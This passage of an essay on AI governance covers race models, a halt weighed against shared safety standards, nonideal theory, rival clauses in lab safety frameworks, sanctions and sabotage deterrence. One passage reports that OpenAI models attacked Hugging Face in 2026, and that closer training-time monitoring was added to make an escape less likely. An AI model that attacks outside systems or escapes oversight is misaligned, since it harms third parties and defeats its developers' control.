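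The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

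In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume development, so each can threaten to race if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find that this threat can help restrain both, though hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A treaty could make this threat a fallback rule that releases every party from the limit after a breach. The rule would do no harm if it deterred every breach, but if it failed once, the parties would start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

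### A halt compared with shared safety standards

A milder fallback would let the other developers resume training under strict safety standards. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much this could help.

Five frontier developers are choosing between two rules. Under a halt, nobody trains a more capable model. Under shared safety standards, the developers continue training but test their models and protect the weights. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe per year.

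| | Everyone complies | Someone defects |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.1% | 3% |
| Shared safety standards | 1% | 1.5% |

The halt is much safer than the shared standards if everyone complies, but more dangerous if someone defects, because a reckless developer then takes the lead while the careful ones have stopped. Under the shared standards, the careful developers keep up and can use their own models to study the danger and defend against it.

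Let q be the chance that all five developers comply. The risk in percent is 0.1q + 3(1 − q) under the halt and q + 1.5(1 − q) under the standards, so the halt is safer only if q exceeds 62.5 percent. If the developers act independently, each must have about a 91 percent chance of complying to reach that threshold (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). That is a lot to expect, because these companies have kept their voluntary pledges unevenly.

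Now add the fallback. If inspectors detect a breach in time, the compliant developers move to the shared standards and the risk becomes 1.5 percent instead of 3. Let d be the probability of detecting a breach in time, which depends on inspections and on the length of a training run. The risk under the halt is then 0.1q + (1 − q)(1.5d + 3(1 − d)), and the halt is safer than the standards if

q > 1.5(1 − d) / (0.9 + 1.5(1 − d)).

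At d = 0.8, q must exceed only 25 percent, so each developer needs to be about 76 percent reliable instead of 91. At d = 0, the fallback never takes effect, so q must again exceed 62.5 percent.

| Chance that all comply | Halt alone | Halt with fallback (d = 0.8) | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.55% | 0.95% | 1.25% |
| 70% | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 0.39% | 0.27% | 1.05% |

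The fallback could itself reduce compliance, because a developer that dislikes the halt may be more willing to break it if doing so lets everyone train again. If q falls from 70 to 50 percent, the risk under the halt falls only from 0.97 to 0.95 percent, so nearly all the benefit disappears. Below about 49 percent, the fallback makes the halt more dangerous. Drafters could prevent this by excluding the offender from the relaxed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes asking which agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race.

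Developers may also comply more readily with the shared standards, because the standards demand less. If everyone were certain to follow them, the risk under the standards would be 1 percent. The halt alone would then be safer only if q exceeded 69 percent, instead of 62.5 percent, and the halt with a fallback only if q exceeded 47 percent, instead of 25 percent.

Standards may achieve less than drafters expect. In Gan's scenario, requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety work from 5 to 25 percent leads the labs to race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

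Developers probably wouldn't act independently of one another, so one breach could lead to others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

If each of the five developers is 80 percent reliable and they act independently, the probability that all five comply, q, is only 33 percent. If they either all comply or all defect, q is 80 percent. Correlation can make the halt look better, but it also weakens the fallback, because after a breach there might be no developers left to follow the standards.

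Finally, a halt may become harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing while training is on hold, so a developer that breaks away later can advance faster. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause but fewer than 6 after two years. Gan calculates that cooperation could last until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring cost half as much. These figures are illustrative too, but they suggest that drafters should recalculate q and d as a halt continues.

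### The "bad effects" criticism

The halt without a fallback illustrates what Weinberg, in *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing*, calls the bad effects criticism of ideal theory. Philosophers who make this criticism argue that principles chosen by assuming ideal conditions could have poor or even disastrous results if we followed them in the actual world.

Weinberg cites Colin Farrelly's objection to Rawls, who doesn't allow a society to sacrifice basic liberties for a fairer distribution of wealth. Farrelly points out that protecting liberties costs money. Where resources are short or many people break the law, a government that followed Rawls could spend nearly everything on tiny improvements in protecting liberties, when the same money would have relieved a lot of hardship. An AI treaty body could make a similar mistake by spending its whole budget on finding the last few undeclared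 chips while thieves copied model weights from declared data centres.

Kates shares this worry in *Justice in Nonideal Theory*, which distinguishes "monists" from "dualists". Monists use the same principles in both situations or derive the nonideal ones from the ideal ones, while dualists think each situation needs its own. The halt with a fallback fits the dualist view fairly well, because the drafters choose the shared standards for how well they work after a breach, not as a weaker version of the halt.

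Weinberg replies that nonideal theory can have bad effects too. People who start from the world as it is tend to prefer what they already have and adjust their wishes to what seems available. They may also keep repairing an institution they ought to replace. And they are bad at predicting what is possible. A 1950 magazine article about life in the year 2000 correctly predicted that people would shop by picture phone. But its author failed to imagine that women's lives would change, and expected housewives to clean waterproof furniture with a hose.

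Weinberg doubts that game theory can show how people's attitudes would change under a rule that nobody has tried, because the modeller has to decide in advance how the players will respond. This doubt applies to the race models and to the comparison of the halt with the standards, where q is an assumption.

Even so, underestimating compliance adds less risk in the invented example than overestimating it. Choosing the standards when everyone would have kept the halt adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with 1.5 points for choosing the halt without a fallback when someone defects. Drafters who are unsure about compliance therefore have some reason to lean towards the standards or to include a fallback.

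Weinberg thinks we can use ideal theories as an outside standard for judging present arrangements, or as a source of ideas for experiments, but does not conclude that we should put them straight into practice. We learn something even from an experiment with an unwelcome result, and people who try a demanding rule may become more able to follow it.

Governments could try a halt for three months and see who complied. On the invented numbers, though, even three months with a defector would carry a risk of about 0.75 percent. Trying a register of data centres or the shared standards would be safer, but governments would learn less about how developers behave under a halt.

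## What compliant parties owe and may do when others do not comply

If one developer broke a three-month trial halt, the others would have to decide whether to keep to it, do more than it required, or resume training. Governments would also have to decide what they could do to the developer that broke it.

### Doing one's share, or more, or less

Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers groups whose members can avert a harm together and divide the work fairly. If some members don't do their part, the rest can do their fair share, more than that, or less.

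Kugelberg and Stemplowska use a case from Peter Singer to discuss the problem. Ten adults stand beside a pond where ten children are drowning, and any one of the adults could save them all. A fair share is one child each, but nine adults walk away. Most people think the tenth adult should then rescue all ten children, just as if a fallen tree had stopped the other nine adults from reaching the shore.

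Liam Murphy defends doing one's fair share and no more. He holds that a duty to help belongs collectively to everyone able to help, and that each person owes only the portion that would be theirs if all complied. Miller reaches a similar conclusion by another route. The adults who walked away remain responsible for the children they left, so their responsibility doesn't pass to the one who stayed. (Neither philosopher would let the children drown. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some emergencies, and Miller thinks the tenth adult has a humanitarian duty, though not a duty of justice.)

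Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that duties do change with what others do. If one adult easily rescues all ten children, the other nine adults have no one left to rescue. Since one person doing more can reduce the others' shares to nothing, Murphy needs to explain why one person doing less can't increase them. Against Miller, they point out that we don't refuse to help victims of wrongdoing just because the wrongdoers are responsible.

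Murphy's argument covers only duties to help. He thinks each person has a duty not to harm others, whatever anyone else does. Many AI safety rules impose this second duty, because they forbid developers to endanger people. A developer therefore can't appeal to Murphy to justify skipping its safety tests because a rival skipped them. His argument fits shared work better, such as paying for inspectors or researching safety methods.

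### When restraint still helps

Valentini gives an example for each of the three answers. In one, Sandra is wealthy and lives in an unjust society. She gives away the amount that would end poverty if everyone else gave their share, but nobody else does. If she could give much more with little sacrifice, many people would think she ought to do so.

The seven compliant developers in the earlier example may be in her position. On Moen's account, they are still entitled to fourteen very large training runs a year between them, although three others have carried out fifteen and the agreed total was only twenty. If each run carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreed total would have meant a risk of about 2 percent a year, but 29 runs mean about 2.9 percent. The seven could bring it back to 2 percent by cutting their own runs from fourteen to five. They probably should if they can postpone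 nine runs cheaply, but it would be unreasonable to ask for the full cut if it would bankrupt some of them.

Cutting back would also help the offenders, who would get their extra runs without adding to the total danger. The three offenders exceeded their combined share of six runs by nine, so a fallback rule could correct this by deducting nine runs from their allowance in later years and giving those runs to the developers that cut back.

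*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that people who fail to contribute treat the others unfairly when they are to blame for the failure and it leaves a burden for the others to take up. A developer that miscounted its runs despite taking proper care would not have treated anyone unfairly in this sense, so the drafters of such a rule might reduce its deduction.

Valentini's second example is Hugh, who spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, which is his fair share. Others don't campaign, but more hours from Hugh would make little difference because the movement needs more people, so perhaps he owes only the five hours. Likewise, a developer that has already lobbied for a compute threshold may achieve little by lobbying twice as hard, because legislators would learn more from hearing that its rivals also accept the threshold.

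### When restraint is futile

In the third example, Jason knows that the authorities are about to unjustly jail an activist, Luc. A large protest would stop them, but nobody else will join, and protesting alone would only get Jason into trouble. Valentini thinks it isn't obvious that he still has to protest.

A developer far behind the leader is in a similar position if the danger depends only on the most capable model and the leader ignores a halt.

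Even if Jason may stay at home, he must not help the police arrest Luc. Similarly, a developer may be free to resume training that adds no danger, but it must still protect its model weights and contain its models during tests. Some people also refuse to take part in something they cannot stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company rather than contribute to what Coxon saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control.

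Developers have an interest in believing that their own restraint is futile. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A general slowdown may have that effect, but precautions against accidents with a company's own models are much less likely to.

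OpenAI took such precautions in the summer of 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. It also began monitoring models more closely during training, which uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. These measures make an escape less likely whether or not any rival adopts them.

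They still take up the company's time, and OpenAI has since argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing agreed capability thresholds. The proposal does not yet specify the exact threshold.

### Company clauses on careless rivals

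Some companies have put in writing how they might respond to a careless rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. But if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

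It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

The clause makes most sense for deliberate misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards will stop fewer attackers if anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model. The clause makes much less sense for accidents, since a careless rival doesn't make an escaped OpenAI model any less dangerous. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from weakening its containment because a rival is careless, but the clause doesn't distinguish misuse from accidents.

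That condition works badly if several companies adopt it. Suppose a careless developer creates a 3 percent chance of severe harm each year, and five others would each add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each of the five could call its addition insignificant, but together they would raise the risk to 4 percent.

A fair fallback rule in a treaty would require a broken promise and an independent finding, and would put pressure on the offender until it complied. OpenAI's clause has none of these features. The rival may never have promised the safeguards OpenAI compares it against. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee. The rival loses nothing when OpenAI lowers its safeguards, while the public faces any added risk. OpenAI doesn't have to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. The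 clause is therefore closer to an exemption that OpenAI can grant itself, although its conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its safety group bases its judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient partly on the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, applies to that judgment.

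The conditions are hard to check because the framework is vague about OpenAI's normal standard. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages, and concludes that it guarantees no mitigation practices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes the framework as a weak commitment because it doesn't specify a level of assurance.

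The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this at least committed the company to some effort to address the rival's conduct.

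OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but did not mention the clause on rivals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on 1 September the company was still using the framework to classify its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reports that in late September the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

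Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop any system it could not sufficiently safeguard if proceeding posed an unacceptable risk. This promise has no exception for careless rivals. But the clause lets OpenAI change which safeguards it requires in response to a rival's conduct. The company could reconcile the promise with the clause by limiting the clause to misuse, having outsiders confirm the facts, and letting each relaxation of safeguards expire after, say, 90 days.

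### Rawls on pressure, force and assistance

Governments can act against a violator as well as change their own conduct. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls recommends that well-ordered peoples first expose an outlaw state's abuses in a shared forum such as the United Nations. He doubts that criticism will work on its own, so he would also deny the state economic aid and refuse to admit it as a member in good standing to mutually beneficial arrangements. He allows force only for self-defence, which can include defending allies, and, in grave cases where sanctions have failed, for intervention to protect human rights.

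After discovering a hidden training run, governments could publish the evidence and then stop selling chips to the offender. It is much less clear that they could use force under Rawls's principles, because training a model is neither an attack nor a human rights abuse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team believes that deploying one unaligned superintelligence would be more catastrophic than nuclear war. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is might therefore disagree about whether a strike on a data centre is self-defence or aggression.

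The duty to assist burdened societies ends once they can run their own affairs reasonably, even if they are still fairly poor. Rawls adds that money alone is rarely enough, because political culture matters too.

An AI agreement could apply this by having richer parties train inspectors and pay for monitoring equipment until a poorer state could run its own register of data centres. They would not owe that state help in building its own frontier AI developer. MIRI's draft treaty gives poorer states no extra money, but MIRI's governance team recommends technical assistance and cost-sharing for them. The team also suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, which would give poorer states another reason to join.

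These forms of help easily pass Rawls's test of permissibility. They are also likely to be effective if the state lacks the means to comply rather than the will. They may be harder to achieve politically, since legislators in rich countries would have to pay for data-centre inspectors abroad.

### When the leading powers break the rules

Rawls mostly assumes that well-ordered peoples follow the rules and respond to others who don't. Förster (2016) objects in *Probing the Limits of Rawls's Realistic Utopia* that Rawls relies on ideal agents even in nonideal theory, and so ignores the possibility that liberal and decent societies might break the rules. Rawls does mention that the United States helped overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, but he blames the flaws of actual democracies and doesn't work out how other well-ordered peoples should respond.

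Förster's objection is serious for AI because the United States and China would lead enforcement of most proposed agreements and are also home to most developers that could break them.

The Iran nuclear deal shows how little compliant parties may be able to do when a powerful party abandons an agreement. The United States left the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's limits. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but American sanctions deterred most of their companies from trading with Iran. The Europeans set up a payment channel, but it handled hardly any trade. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

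Smaller states might have more leverage over AI. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all AI processors, and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. A treaty could oblige these companies' governments to stop supplies to any party that an independent body found in breach, including the United States. Those governments would probably still hesitate, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support.

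### Chips, trade and researchers

A state that never joined a treaty hasn't broken it, so measures against it can't be penalties for a breach. The mildest measure is refusing to sell it AI chips. Governments may generally choose their trading partners unless they have promised otherwise, and a non-party hasn't accepted the duties that would entitle it to normal cooperation in May's sense. The refusal is harder to justify if it also deprives hospitals and universities of chips, but supervised access to the coalition's computers would reduce that harm.

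A chip ban is politically possible because so few companies make advanced chips, though the coalition would need China as well as the American allies. Its effectiveness would depend partly on how many chips the non-party already has. At the speeds used earlier, 1,000 Nvidia H100s would take about 1,170 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 130 days, or in about 33 days if it becomes six times as efficient every year.

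The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a non-party state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage, and that its chips would gradually wear out. The research estimate is more plausible if the coalition stops publishing better training methods, since the non-party could otherwise use them without doing the research itself.

The team also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties. Companies outside the treaty could otherwise undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring. Such a ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rule and is similarly easy to defend if it exempts states that comply without joining. It would be less effective against a non-party with a large domestic market or a project that didn't need customers.

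Broader sanctions do worse on Rawls's tests. They can impoverish people who had no say in their government's AI policy, and governments that have valuable trade with the target often won't agree to them. Sanctions also don't always stop a determined government, as North Korea's nuclear weapons show, though they may discourage others from following its example.

Researchers could also move to a non-party and take their knowledge with them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would therefore make it illegal for people from member states to help with banned research anywhere. It would also fund jobs in safer fields for researchers with sensitive knowledge and discourage them from travelling to rogue states. Funding jobs is plainly permissible and might work well, because few people can advance frontier AI. Banning travel would be harder to justify, because international human rights law protects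 the right to leave any country, although it allows necessary restrictions for national security.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state makes such a bid, its rivals can disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper says the major powers are already roughly in this position, and suggests stabilising it by making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

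This kind of deterrence does well on political possibility because it needs no treaty, Senate votes or trust. But it responds to noncompliance without an agreed rule, so each state decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance.

Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the analogy with nuclear weapons is weak, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable but no clear event marks the moment when a rival's AI project becomes intolerable. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state might miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for it, and the second error could start a war.

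Nuclear powers deterred one another even though they left some of their red lines vague, but they could count on a nuclear strike to do enormous damage, whereas sabotage may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which accepts sabotage as one measure among several, warns that states that doubt they can stop a forbidden project may abandon the agreement and join the race.

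Sabotage also makes the assurance problem worse. If governments regularly interfere with one another's data centres, an ordinary hardware failure may look like an attack, and each government has more reason to hide its projects, which makes inspection harder.

Sabotage is also the hardest of these measures to justify morally. It conflicts with non-intervention, one of the principles of Rawls's ideal theory. A state might still be justified in secretly corrupting a training run if it had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe and no milder option. Bombing a data centre would require even stronger evidence, because it would probably kill people and could lead to war between nuclear powers.

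### Who decides, and by what right

Whoever enforces a rule needs a credible finding that someone has broken it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one body can establish the facts and another can choose the response. After the convention's investigators reported on Syria's chemical attacks, the member states voted in 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights under the convention. An AI treaty could similarly let technical experts, including some from states without frontier developers, establish whether a forbidden training run took place. The parties would then vote on a response, with the accused state abstaining.

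That vote could not by itself impose duties on a non-party. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, and in 2004 it required all of them to work to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It could do something similar for AI. But the United States and China could each veto a resolution aimed at itself, so in practice the Council could restrain only weaker states, unless both agreed to bind themselves.

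A coalition could also appeal to a duty that states have even if they have signed no AI treaty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. The Court found that Albania must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A similar duty could forbid a state from letting an AI developer expose the rest of the world to a serious danger.

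This duty would cover much less than a treaty. Suppose the parties set their limit at 10²⁴ operations, as a precaution well below the level they consider dangerous. If a non-party trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the parties could refuse to sell it more chips, but the run might not have wronged anyone. If the parties had good evidence that a larger run would produce a model nobody could control, they could demand that the non-party stop the run.

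The demand would be awkward if the state making it were breaking the rules too. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a similar problem, whether a group of states that refuses to admit its share of refugees may force other states to admit theirs. The group may wrong the states it coerces, but those states still have duties to the refugees and perhaps are not permitted to resist. Suppose the United States secretly exceeded a compute threshold while forcing a smaller country to halt a dangerous run. The smaller country could justly complain of American hypocrisy, but it would still have to stop the run because the run would also endanger people in other countries.
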